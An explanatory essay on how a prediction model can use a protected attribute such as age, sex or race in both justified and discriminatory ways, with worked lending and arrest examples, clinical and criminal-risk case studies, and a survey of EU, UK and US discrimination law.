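# Separating justified from discriminatory uses of a protected attribute in one prediction model

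## How one attribute can be used in two ways by the same model

A prediction model is a formula, fitted to past cases, that uses known facts about a person to estimate something unknown. Lenders use such models to decide who gets a loan, employers to shortlist applicants, and courts to judge the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The law in many countries restricts unequal treatment based on sex, age, race and certain other personal characteristics, called protected attributes. A single model can use one of these attributes both in a way that most people would accept and in a way that discriminates. Attempts to remove the discrimination by deleting the attribute from the data or forcing every group to the same average do not separate the two uses.

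A hypothetical lender's model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, the estimated percentage chance of a good loan. The model's inputs, called features, include the applicant's age and the length of their repayment record. Its target, the outcome the lender trained it to predict, is whether an application led to a loan that the borrower repaid. Age, the protected attribute, affects the score in two ways. Older applicants have had more years to borrow and repay, so their records are longer, and a long record is a good reason to expect repayment. But the model also subtracts points from anyone aged 62 or older, because its training data contain few good loans to that age group. For years the lender's staff turned away many such applicants who would have repaid, and the database records every refused application as "not good", alongside the defaults.

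The points deducted at 62 come from label bias, which is error in the recorded target that differs between groups, often because past decisions were discriminatory. The lender wants to know who would repay, but its records show only who did repay among the applicants staff approved. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) treats a substitute target of this kind as a possible source of discrimination in its own right. High accuracy doesn't rule out this bias, because the lender checks its predictions against the same faulty record. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) describes the extreme case, in which a model that makes no errors on its training data has exactly as much discrimination in its predictions as those data contain. The lender's practice of keeping refused applications in the database also matters.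 If it had left them out, the model would have had few older borrowers to learn from, and its estimates for them would have been unreliable but not necessarily low. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) links under-representation in lending data to this kind of uncertainty.

Both halves of the example have counterparts in real lending. FICO, the company behind a leading US credit score, writes in *Age Before Beauty, Credit Worthiness Before Youth* that age is not an input to the score, but that people over 60 have longer credit histories and fewer missed payments than people under 30. The average FICO score in March 2026 was 714, and according to NerdWallet's *Average Credit Score by Age*, only the two oldest age groups were above it. In *The Age Gap in Mortgage Access*, Amornsiripanitch (2023) studied millions of US mortgage applications and found that lenders reject older people's refinancing applications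 more often, even when comparing applications to the same lender and controlling for the applicant, the property and the loan.

That finding does not show that the lenders were wrong. *Are Older Mortgage Applicants More Likely to Be Rejected?*, a brief on the same question from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, gives mortality risk as a possible explanation, since a borrower's death makes early repayment or foreclosure more likely. It concludes that the lenders may not have broken any fair-lending rule. We cannot tell from refusals alone whether the people refused would have repaid. For the invented lender, we assume that they would have.

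Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment on grounds of a protected attribute, and its nearest US equivalent is disparate treatment. Indirect discrimination, whose nearest US equivalent is disparate impact, is a neutral rule that puts a group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. The points deducted at 62 are direct discrimination. US credit rules let a sound scoring system use age but forbid counting it against an applicant aged 62 or older, according to *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. A rule that rewards long repayment records is neutral on its face, and a lender could defend it under the UK statute quoted in *Fair Enough?* (2023) as "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Whether US credit law covers indirect discrimination is now in dispute. The CFPB dropped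 disparate impact in April 2026, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026), and two organisations sued over the change in October, according to their lawyers' announcement, Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

### Three routes from age to the score

Age can reach the lender's score in three ways.

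1. As an input. The data contain an age column, and the formula subtracts points from 62 upwards.
2. Through features that age influences. Growing older lengthens a person's repayment record. It also brings a pension, and the application form has a box for pension income.
3. Through features that merely correlate with age. First names go in and out of fashion, so a name hints at a year of birth, though growing older changes nobody's name.

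A proxy is a feature that stands in for a protected attribute in a prediction. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) sets two conditions for a proxy: a part of the model must be statistically associated with the attribute, and that part must influence the output. The lender could keep every applicant's first name on file without harm if the formula gave names no weight. The pension box meets both conditions once the model uses it as a sign that staff would have refused the applicant.

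A model can use a protected attribute through other variables in both justified and discriminatory ways. In this example, repayment record and pension income both depend on age. Repayment record is a sound reason for a higher score, but the model mostly uses pension income to identify people to mark down. *Visual Analysis of Discrimination in Machine Learning* (2020) gives a similar toy example in college admissions, where race correlates with both the applicant's choice of major and the applicant's postcode. The paper counts the path through the major as a justified difference, since the major offers objective information about the admission, and the path through the postcode as indirect discrimination. The correlations alone don't show which path is justified, so someone has to make that judgement.

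### Deleting the age column

Suppose 100 people under 62 and 100 people aged 62 or older apply for loans. Forty of the younger applicants and 80 of the older ones have a long repayment record. At any age, 90 per cent of people with a long record would repay, as would 60 per cent of those with a short one. In the past, staff approved every younger applicant and refused one in three older applicants, regardless of their record. The database therefore contains good loans for only 60 per cent of older applicants with long records (two-thirds of 90 per cent) and 40 per cent of those with short records (two-thirds of 60 per cent).

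| Applicants | Would repay (%) | Score with age as an input | Score with age deleted | Score with averages made equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 62, short record | 60 | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| Under 62, long record | 90 | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| 62 or older, short record | 60 | 40 | 55 | 56 |
| 62 or older, long record | 90 | 60 | 70 | 76 |
| Average, under 62 | 72 | 72 | 61 | 72 |
| Average, 62 or older | 84 | 56 | 67 | 72 |

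Based on their chances of repaying, the older applicants should score 12 points higher on average than the younger ones. When the model uses age as an input, they score 16 points lower. This gap combines two effects, since longer records raise the older applicants' average by 12 points and past refusals lower it by 28. An auditor who compares the two groups' averages sees only the 16-point gap.

A model trained without the protected attribute is an unaware model. Here it would be the same credit model, fitted to the same past applications without the age column. Deleting the column stops age from entering the formula directly, but age can still influence it through other features. The model now has only the repayment record to use, and most people with long records are older people, a third of whom staff had refused. A long record is therefore worth only 15 points, down from 30 for a younger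 applicant and 20 for an older one. How much of the penalty a feature absorbs depends on how closely it tracks age. The older group's average rises to 67, which is 6 points above the younger group's but still only half the lead it should have. The penalty now also affects people staff never treated badly, such as a 40-year-old with a long record, whose score drops from 90 to 70.

Deleting age achieves nothing if another feature is a good enough proxy for it. If everyone aged 62 or older drew a pension and nobody younger did, a model that used the pension box could exactly reproduce the scores in the "age as an input" column. The direct discrimination would then look like a neutral rule about pensions. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) illustrates this with a linear model of loan interest rates. If the prohibited attribute affected the rates in the training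 data, training without it induces indirect discrimination, as redlining did when lenders refused loans by neighbourhood instead of race.

A muted repayment record can also appear in real data. For the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), staff joined a national sample of 301,536 credit records to Social Security data on age, sex and race, built a scoring model from the credit records alone, and compared it with versions fitted to hold age constant. On a scale of 0 to 100, people aged 62 or older scored about 1.5 points lower in the ordinary model than in the age-neutral ones, and people under 30 scored about 0.4 points higher. Much of the difference came from one feature, the average age of a person's accounts, which carried too little weight in the ordinary model. The effect is much smaller than in the table because the target was actual delinquency,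 with no prejudiced staff involved, but it runs in the same direction.

The Federal Reserve called dropping the offending feature counterproductive, because the feature needed more weight. When staff removed it from the part of the model that scores people with clean files, 46 per cent of the scores moved at least a point in the direction that worsened prediction, and 30 per cent moved that far in the direction that improved it.

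Deletion still has value. In the table, it raises the older group's average by 11 points. If the lender approved everyone who scored 65 or more, the model with age would reject every applicant aged 62 or older, while the unaware model would approve everyone with a long record, young or old, which is the right result on repayment. With a cutoff of 80, however, the unaware model would approve nobody. In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) tested deletion on several datasets, protected attributes and types of model. They found that unaware models could be almost as accurate as models with the attribute and have clearly smaller gaps in approval rates. They accept that deletion is generally not enough to prevent discrimination, and conclude that anyone who puts a protected attribute into a model should give a good reason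 for it. That seems right, but it leaves open what to do about the other routes.

### Forcing equal average scores

The other shortcut is to adjust the model's output. Demographic parity holds when predictions have the same distribution in every group, and its weakest form requires only equal averages. The lender could make both groups average 72 by adding 16 points to the score of every applicant aged 62 or older, as in the last column of the table.

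But a 65-year-old with a long record now scores 76, while a 40-year-old with the same record scores 90. Among people with short records, the older ones still score 4 points lower. Across the whole older group, people score an average of 12 points lower than younger people with the same record, which equals the advantage their longer records should have given them. The group's average therefore looks fair, even though the adjustment has cancelled the justified difference and left part of the old penalty in place.

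Full parity requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in both groups. Forty per cent of the younger group score 90 and the rest score 60, so the older group would have to be split in the same proportions. Of the eighty older members with long records, forty would get 90 and forty would get 60, even though nothing in their records distinguishes them.

Parity fails here because it compares groups as wholes, regardless of why they differ. Höltgen and Oliver note the usual objection that strict parity can reduce accuracy, especially when the groups' true rates differ, as they do for this lender. They reply that this objection applies to removing the gap entirely, and that narrowing it is often worthwhile if accuracy hardly suffers. According to *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), a lending model can also satisfy parity while requiring systematically more improvement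 from one group's members than from the other's.

### The order of the work

No real lender has the "would repay" column. Separating the two uses without it takes five steps, and their order matters.

The lender or auditor must first decide which uses of age are justified. The split into 12 points and 28 assumed that a long repayment record is a fair reason for a higher score. Someone who thought that this mainly rewards people for being born earlier would count the 12 points as discriminatory too. The answer can also change with the group at risk. *findr* (2026) compares credit models on eight public datasets, all with age as the protected attribute and divided at 25. There, the people who may need protection are the young, and the length of the record is the suspect feature. Better data would not settle the question. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter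 and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes measurement bias, which comes from how people choose and measure a feature, from historical bias, which already exists in the world and enters the data even when the sampling is perfect. If banks had refused to lend to one group for decades, that group's short records would be accurate, and the lender would still have to decide whether to lower anyone's score because of them.

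The auditor next tests for proxies, which for this lender means checking whether the model uses pension income and first names as substitutes for the deleted column. The auditor then measures how much of the difference between the groups passes through the justified features and how much does not. It makes sense to rebuild the model to keep the first part and drop the second only after this measurement. Finally, the auditor checks the new scores by comparing older and younger applicants with similar repayment records and by looking for the old penalty in features that were not suspected the first time.

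## Whether accuracy justifies using a protected attribute

The invented lender had no good reason to subtract points at 62, because the older applicants its staff turned away would have repaid. Cases in which the attribute does help to predict something are harder to judge. Economists call it statistical discrimination when a decision-maker with no prejudice against a group uses a protected attribute because it carries information about something they legitimately want to know. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of car insurers that charge men more because men have more accidents. Defenders of such uses usually appeal to accuracy.

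### Sex and the risk of reoffending

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate, on a scale of 1 to 10, how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel compared its scores with later reoffending in Broward County, Florida, where the scores ignored sex. Among defendants with a score of seven, fewer than 50 per cent of the women and more than 60 per cent of the men reoffended. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, and this two-point difference held across the range of scores. In many places women reoffend less often than men of the same age with similar criminal histories, so a model that ignores sex overstates the women's risk and understates the men's.

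The error matters once a judge acts on the score. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's framework, a judge should detain a defendant before trial if the probability of a crime exceeds the cost of detention divided by the benefit of preventing the crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone, the cutoff is 50 per cent. A man with a score of seven is then above the cutoff and a woman with the same score is below it, but a score that ignores sex doesn't distinguish between them. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that relying on that score discriminates against women, and that a rule that took sex into account could detain fewer people without reducing public safety.

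In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a similar argument. Eric Loomis's sentencing judge had seen a COMPAS report and called him an extremely high risk. Loomis argued that any use of sex in the score violated his right to due process. The state replied that a tool that ignored sex would be inaccurate for both sexes, and the court agreed that using sex promotes "accuracy that ultimately inures to the benefit of the justice system". The court also found no proof that the judge had relied on sex, and the judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The court did not decide whether using sex this way violates equal protection, because Loomis had not raised it. Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, therefore treat the case as only a first sign that such uses can be lawful.

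Accuracy can justify only a specific use of a protected attribute, and the court never established which use of sex it was approving. The formula was a trade secret. Loomis believed it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed it assessed everyone in the same way and then compared each defendant with others of the same sex. Counting maleness as a risk factor would lower women's scores relative to men's, which is the correction the Broward figures support. Ranking women only against other women could do the opposite. A woman whose record is long for a woman but ordinary for a man would move up the scale, and a score of seven would then overstate women's risk even more than before.

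### Race in clinical prediction

Medicine allows a cleaner test, because whether someone develops cancer does not depend on a police officer's decision. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, recruited mainly from community health centres in twelve southeastern US states. Sixty-nine per cent were Black and the rest were white. None had a history of colorectal cancer. They built two models of the risk of developing the disease within ten years. Both used age, sex, screening history, habits such as smoking, and whether the person knew of a relative with the disease. One model also used race, and gave family history a different weight for Black and white participants.

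They expected family history to be less informative for Black participants, because clinicians record it less reliably for them. Of the Black participants, 7.2 per cent did not know their family history, compared with 4.4 per cent of white participants. Black participants were also less likely to report an affected relative (5.9 against 8.4 per cent), although they developed the cancer slightly more often. In the unaware model, a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.26 regardless of race. When the model could use race, it multiplied the odds by 1.80 for white participants and by 1.02, almost no effect, for Black participants. Among people who reported no family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of white participants.

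Adding race barely improved the model's accuracy by the usual measure. The chance that the model would rank a random person who developed cancer above a random person who did not rose from 0.606 to 0.613, where 0.5 is guesswork. But adding race had a large effect on who would count as high-risk. Black participants' share of the riskier half of the sample rose from 66.1 per cent to 74.4 per cent. The study's rounded figures imply that about 72 per cent of the cancers occurred in Black participants, so the model without race directed too little screening towards them.

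In other clinical formulas, an adjustment for race has harmed Black patients. Equations that estimate kidney function from creatinine, a substance in the blood, used to raise the result for Black patients by about 16 per cent. Their developers supposed that Black Americans had more creatinine because they had more muscle. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the adjustment made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. In *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023) object to any algorithm that uses race as a proxy for biological differences, but they don't ask clinicians to ignore race. They recommend a "race-aware approach" that considers social and environmental causes of ill health, including structural racism.

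Zink and colleagues used race to correct for a known weakness in the records and checked the result against actual cancer cases. The kidney equations used race as a proxy for muscle mass, which a clinic could have measured in each patient.

### Objections to accurate generalisations

Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, imagines an ambitious young woman applying for a job. The employer hesitates because women leave promising careers for family reasons more often than men, although she has never considered leaving. She objects, "Don't judge me by my group!" She wants the employer to consider what she has done and intends to do, rather than what other women have done.

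One reply is that every prediction judges people by a group. If the employer ignores her sex, it will judge her by how other people with her degree and experience turned out. Ignoring sex does not help the woman with a COMPAS score of seven, because she is then treated as a typical member of a group that also includes higher-risk men. Hinsch thinks the main fault is usually too little information, which an employer can remedy by considering more about each applicant. But Hinsch concedes that an applicant's sex could still count against her after the employer had considered everything else. Unlike the degree she earned, her sex is not something she chose, and it does not make anyone better or worse at the job. Hinsch answers that relevance in statistical scoring means predictive value and has nothing to do with causes. That describes how scoring works without showing that it is fair. Still,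 anyone who insists that people should be judged only on their own conduct would also have to give up using family history in cancer screening, which few patients would want.

A true generalisation can also compound an earlier injustice. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, who has developed this argument, has written about insurers that refused to cover battered women. Abuse does make a claim more likely, but refusing cover adds to the harm the abuser has done. Hinsch describes a similar process in hiring. Groups that have done badly in the past look like worse prospects, so employers offer them worse jobs, and the inequality continues.

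Ignoring the attribute can also compound an injustice. Hospitals and clinics have kept poorer family histories for Black patients, and because of those gaps, the cancer model that left out race resulted in less screening for them. Hellman's argument is therefore a strong objection to using an attribute to further burden people because of a wrong they have suffered, but a much weaker one to using it to repair the damage.

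Using a protected attribute also burdens people who do not fit their group's pattern. If courts raise men's scores, they will detain some men who would never have reoffended, partly because of what other men did. Accuracy on average does not help these men. The usual reply is that any imperfect score produces such errors, and ignoring sex shifts more of them onto women. Hinsch turns this reply into a test of equal treatment, which a procedure passes if its predictions are right equally often in every group, so that a woman labelled high-risk is as likely to be high-risk as a man with the same label. The Broward scores fail this test because, if a court treated a seven as a prediction of reoffending, the prediction would be wrong for more than half of the women and fewer than 40 per cent of the men.

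Passing the test does not show that a model is fair. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default at the same rate, the bank's risk estimates are equally reliable for both groups, yet it can use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in areas with high default rates. Hinsch's requirement that a model also predict reasonably well partly answers this problem, because a model that ignores obvious evidence may not meet it. Hinsch adds that even a fair procedure can impose unreasonable burdens, and that we should consider its effect on the people it hurts most as well as its average effect. For example, a low credit rating caused by frequent house moves does more damage to someone on a low income than to a well-paid professional.

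### When accuracy is no evidence

The argument from accuracy fails when the target is faulty, as the lender's was. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their data show only whom the police caught. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, especially for minor drug use.

Two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people behave identically. In each group, 500 people have a 60 per cent chance of offending in any year, and the other 500 have a 20 per cent chance. The police arrest 40 per cent of offenders in group A and 80 per cent in group B. A developer trains a model to predict next year's arrests from last year's.

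| People | Number | Offend next year | Arrests next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, arrest last year | 160 | 80 (50%) | 32 (20%) |
| Group B, arrest last year | 320 | 160 (50%) | 128 (40%) |
| Group A, no arrest last year | 840 | 320 (38%) | 128 (15%) |
| Group B, no arrest last year | 680 | 240 (35%) | 192 (28%) |

If group membership is an input, the model reproduces the percentages in the last column, scoring members of group B 13 to 20 points higher than members of group A with the same history. If a court used this model to detain the 1,000 people with the highest scores, it would detain everyone in group B and nobody in group A, preventing 320 arrests. With an unaware model, the court would detain the 480 people with an arrest last year and pick another 520 at random from the rest. That would prevent about 269 arrests, so the model that uses group membership is much better by this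 measure.

But the court wanted to prevent crimes. Of the people it detains using group membership, 400 would have offended, compared with about 432 of those it detains using the unaware model. The attribute has made the model worse, and nobody could discover this from the arrest data. An auditor who applied Hinsch's test to arrests would also miss the problem, because the scores match the arrest rates in both groups. However, Hinsch makes reliable data a condition of fair scoring, and this model does not meet it.

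Group membership does carry some information about offending in this example. Among people with no arrest last year, those in group B are slightly less likely to offend, because a clean record is stronger evidence of not offending where the police catch most offenders. A model trained on actual offending would lower their scores by about 3 points, but the model trained on arrests raises them by 13.

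Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, give a general rule for such cases. A builder should leave out a feature if, with the other features held fixed, it correlates with the recorded target and the true outcome in opposite directions. They suggest that geography may meet this condition in models that predict arrest, because of where police forces send their officers. The rule is hard to apply because the data don't include the true outcome, so the builder needs outside evidence about how the errors in the recorded target arose.

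The same doubt applies to the Broward figures. Among defendants who scored seven, the recorded reoffending rate for women was less than five-sixths of the rate for men. The true rates could be equal if women who reoffended were correspondingly less likely to be caught. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, where recording errors are probably smaller. Criminologists have long found that women commit much less violence than men, so label bias probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

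Extending that confidence to race would be a mistake. Wang (2025) argues in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that researchers must justify applying a method designed for one protected attribute to another. Wang notes, for example, that US neighbourhoods are often segregated by race but not by gender. Heavy policing of particular neighbourhoods will therefore distort arrest rates by race far more than by sex.

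### How people respond to blind and tailored scores

Much of the public opposition to using race or sex in risk scores depends on the effects people expect rather than on principle. Nyarko and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,009 US adults in 2020 about tools for deciding whom to release before trial. Without further information, 90 per cent preferred a tool that ignored race to one that used it, and 65 per cent preferred a tool that ignored sex. Other participants first read a short passage in which experts argued that ignoring the attribute would overstate the risk posed by Black or female defendants. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the tool that ignores the attribute) to 3 (strongly prefer the tool that uses it), this group's average answer was close to zero. Smaller samples of 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers shifted by similar amounts.

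A third set of participants saw invented release rates. The blind tool always released half of each group, while the tailored tool released between 30 and 70 per cent of Black or female defendants. Support for the tailored tool rose with the share it released. When it released fewer Black defendants than the blind tool, participants answered much like those who had received no information, so most people had probably assumed that using race would hurt Black defendants. When asked which of two reasons for ignoring race or sex came closer to their own view, most participants chose a statement about treating people as individuals over one about outcomes, but the passage increased support for the tailored tool even among these participants.

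The survey does not show that participants were right to change their minds. In the passage about race, the experts argued that police arrest Black men for minor violations and let white men go, so the same number of past arrests indicates less danger in a Black man. That is a good reason to use race if the tool predicts actual offending. But if the tool is trained to predict arrests, using race could raise Black defendants' scores, as it did for group B. Participants read nothing about how the developers had chosen the tool's target.

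The people who use a score also have beliefs of their own about the groups it covers, and removing sex from the score does not remove those beliefs. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2023), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, model someone who starts with a mistaken belief about the difference between women and men and then sees a prediction. A prediction based on both sexes together can correct the person's view of the overall average, but it contains no information about the difference. A sex-specific prediction does, and in the simplest version of the model the person ends up with

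final gap = (1 − *w*) × believed gap + *w* × true gap, where *w* = *nτ*² / (*nτ*² + 2*σ*²).

Here *n* is the number of past cases the prediction is based on, *σ*² is the variation between individuals, and *τ*² measures how unsure the person was initially. Suppose someone believes that women score 10 points lower than men on a test, when they really score 2 points higher. If *w* is one half, sex-specific predictions shrink the gap in that person's estimates from 10 points to 4, while predictions that ignore sex leave it at 10.

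Gillis and colleagues then ran a lab experiment in which participants estimated how well people had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, sex and education, and the average score of similar test-takers. For some participants this average combined men and women, and for others it covered only the test-taker's own sex. Participants who saw the combined average rated women lower than men overall, although the women had done better. With separate averages, the gap in ratings was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers call these results preliminary. Participants seem to have misunderstood how the link between education and performance differed between the sexes. The researchers found little sign that participants marked women down relative to men with the same profile.

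Corbett-Davies and Goel report anecdotal evidence that some judges already discount sex-neutral risk scores for women. If a model omits sex, each judge may adjust for it by a different amount, and nobody can audit those adjustments. A sex-specific score makes the adjustment explicit, but if the target is biased, the score will also mislead judges about the difference between women and men.

### Questions about each use

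Anyone who wants to include a protected attribute should be able to answer four questions about each way the model uses it. Car insurance is a useful test case because Hinsch notes that higher premiums for young drivers do not count as unjustified age discrimination.

Whether accuracy justifies using a protected attribute depends partly on whether the target is sound. A car insurer predicts claims, which follow from crashes its staff do not control. If the target depends on someone's past judgment, as with arrests, loan approvals or managers' ratings, the builder needs evidence from outside those records that the attribute predicts the real outcome.

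Whether accuracy justifies using a protected attribute partly depends on whether a more direct measure is available. If youth matters because young drivers are inexperienced, an insurer can use the number of years since each driver passed the driving test. It should add such measures first and then check how much age still improves the predictions. Sometimes no better measure exists yet. Zink and colleagues defend their use of race given the data that clinics have now, but they also call for better data.

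When a car insurer's model uses age, careful young drivers bear its errors, because they pay higher premiums when other young drivers are reckless. The insurer should compare the errors in each age group with and without age in the model, and find out whether the extra cost is an annoyance or stops some people from driving to work.

The case for using a protected attribute depends partly on whether the prediction brings help or a burden. A higher premium is a burden, and detention is a far heavier one. An unnecessary cancer screening does much less harm than a missed cancer, so the case for using any attribute that finds more of the people at risk is stronger. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues illustrate the easiest case with diabetes screening in the expanded 2023 version of their paper. There are enough blood tests for everyone, so a more accurate estimate for one patient takes nothing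 from another. Transplants also help patients, but organs are scarce, so a formula that moves one patient up the list moves someone else down.

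## What the law says when a model uses the attribute itself

Discrimination law usually bans an attribute from a whole class of decisions, such as hiring or insurance pricing, and then makes exceptions, which differ between attributes and between countries. Whether a particular use is lawful rarely depends on its merits. An EU car insurer may not charge men more than women, even if it has good answers to all four questions, but it may charge young drivers more than older ones on the same kind of evidence.

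### Direct discrimination and disparate treatment

To identify direct discrimination, EU law compares the claimant's treatment with that of another person "in a comparable situation". When a model makes the decision, the treatment is usually a lower score and whatever follows from it, such as a missed interview. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, stress that the claimant doesn't have to show that anyone intended to discriminate. The attribute must have had a significant influence on the treatment, but it need not be the main cause. Once the claimant has shown this, the other side generally can't defend the treatment as justified, though it could in a case of indirect discrimination.

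*James v Eastleigh* (1990) shows that motive matters little. A council let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. A 61-year-old man had to pay, while his wife, also 61, did not. The council wanted to help people living on pensions and had nothing against men. It lost in the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, because the man would have swum free if he had been a woman.

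The UK's current statute, the Equality Act 2010, keeps this approach but makes a large exception for age. Someone accused of direct age discrimination can defend the treatment as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, but the Act has no such general defence for direct sex or race discrimination.

In the US, a claim of disparate treatment requires either intentional discrimination or an explicit classification by the attribute. A model whose score depends on a sex column classifies people explicitly, whatever its builder intended. US and EU law diverge once the builder deletes the column. According to Weerts and colleagues, most scholars have assumed that deletion is enough to avoid disparate treatment, unless someone chose the remaining variables in order to harm a group. The CFPB similarly treats neutral credit criteria as disparate treatment only when they work as proxies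 that someone designed or applied in order to help or harm a group. In the EU, using a model without the column can still be direct discrimination, even without such intent.

Accuracy is not a general defence in EU or US law. An employer who marked down the ambitious young woman in Hinsch's example because women leave more often would break employment law in both, however good the statistics were. This strictness can also make beneficial uses harder to justify. EU law on race has no general exception for accurate prediction, so a European clinic that wanted to use race as Zink and colleagues did, to find more of the people at risk of cancer, would probably have to argue that patients with different risks are not in a comparable situation.

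### When a job requires the attribute

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work, lets an employer select by sex, religion or national origin, but not race, where the attribute is a "bona fide occupational qualification" that the business reasonably needs to operate normally. A separate statute protects workers aged 40 or over and contains the same exception for age. The EU equivalent, the genuine occupational requirement, can also cover race. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, calls it a high bar. For example, a theatre can ask for a woman to play a female role.

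These exceptions are of little use to someone building a scoring model. They let an employer insist on an attribute because of what a particular job involves. If a model takes a few points off every male applicant but still recommends some men, that is evidence that men can do the job.

An employer cannot rely on its customers' preferences either. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in *Bougnaoui* (2017), in which a company had dismissed an engineer after a client objected to her headscarf. Kelly-Lyth applies the ruling to a model that predicts sales. Suppose the model finds that people who speak slowly and use active verbs sell more, and that men are more likely to speak this way. If people who speak this way sell more only because clients prefer dealing with men, the model is effectively predicting the applicant's sex, and using the model to decide promotions could be direct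 discrimination. The sales figures contain the clients' prejudice even if they are accurate, though no manager's opinion has affected them.

EU employment law is more flexible about age. Article 6 of the Employment Equality Directive lets member states permit different treatment by age when it is appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim, such as labour-market policy or vocational training. One example it gives is a maximum recruitment age that leaves a reasonable period of work before retirement. Under a suitable national law, an employer with a long training programme might therefore lawfully turn away a 64-year-old who would soon retire, but it could not turn away a woman because women are statistically more likely to leave.

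An age limit with a legitimate aim can still be unlawful. In *Andersen* (2010), the Court of Justice considered a Danish law that denied severance pay to dismissed workers who could draw an old-age pension from their employer. The Court accepted the law's aim of directing the money to people who needed help finding new work. But it held that the law went further than necessary, because it also denied the payment to people who wanted to postpone their pension and keep working.

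### Age in US credit scores

The US rule on age in credit scoring belongs to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and it is unusually precise. A system that uses age as a variable must be "demonstrably and statistically sound", which means meeting four conditions:

1. The lender bases it on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable recent period.
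2. Its purpose is to evaluate applicants in the lender's legitimate business interests.
3. Its developers use accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when its predictions deteriorate.

The system must also not give a negative value to the age of applicants aged 62 or older. Under the CFPB's definition, a value is negative if it is less favourable than the lender's experience warrants or less favourable than the value given to the most favoured younger group. Suppose a lender gives 10 points to applicants under 30, 20 points to those aged 30 to 49, and 30 points to those aged 50 to 61. Applicants aged 62 or older must then receive at least 30, even if the lender has found that they repay no better than people in their thirties. If it has found that they repay better than everyone else, they should get more than 30.

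The second comparison, with younger applicants, matters most for the invented lender, whose biased records appear to justify the deduction at 62. A rule that only required scores to match experience might allow that deduction. The comparison rules it out regardless of the data, so it protects older people from label bias that neither the lender nor a regulator has noticed. It also makes scores less accurate when older applicants really are worse risks. Younger applicants have no equivalent protection, so a sound system may lower a 25-year-old's score because of age.

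The regulation gives a loan officer less freedom to use age than it gives a sound scoring system, presumably because a lender can test a scoring system on thousands of past loans. An officer may not reject someone for being 60, and may consider age only to assess another relevant fact about that applicant, such as whether the term of a 30-year mortgage would exceed their life expectancy.

Lenders can also use age to choose which scorecard to apply. Some have one for applicants in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else. The CFPB does not regard this as scoring age, because the second scorecard covers a wide age range that includes older people. If a lender gives older applicants their own scorecard, or one that covers a narrow age range, the ban on negative values applies.

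This year's changes to Regulation B left the rule on age in place. The changes took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). In the section on evaluating applications, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) revised only paragraph (a), removing the "effects test" for disparate impact, and the age rule is in paragraph (b). The CFPB's revised commentary still bars scoring systems from using any protected attribute other than age as a variable.

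The same amendments did narrow another exception, which lets for-profit lenders run special purpose credit programmes for people who would otherwise be refused credit. These lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They can still use other protected attributes, including age, but the conditions are stricter, and a lender must show that each participant would have been refused credit because of that attribute.

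### Sex in pensions and insurance

Women live longer than men on average, so a lifetime pension for a woman costs more. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power therefore made its female employees pay almost 15 per cent more into its pension fund than men on the same wage. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court accepted that women live longer on average but held that the practice violated Title VII.

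The Court reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and many women do not live as long as the average man. Those women had taken home less pay for years in return for pension payments they would never receive. Group insurance commonly makes some members subsidise others, for example by charging fit and unfit people the same, so the Court was not persuaded by the department's objection that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. Actuaries could also find differences in life expectancy between races, and the Court thought it clear that an employer could not set take-home pay by race on that basis.

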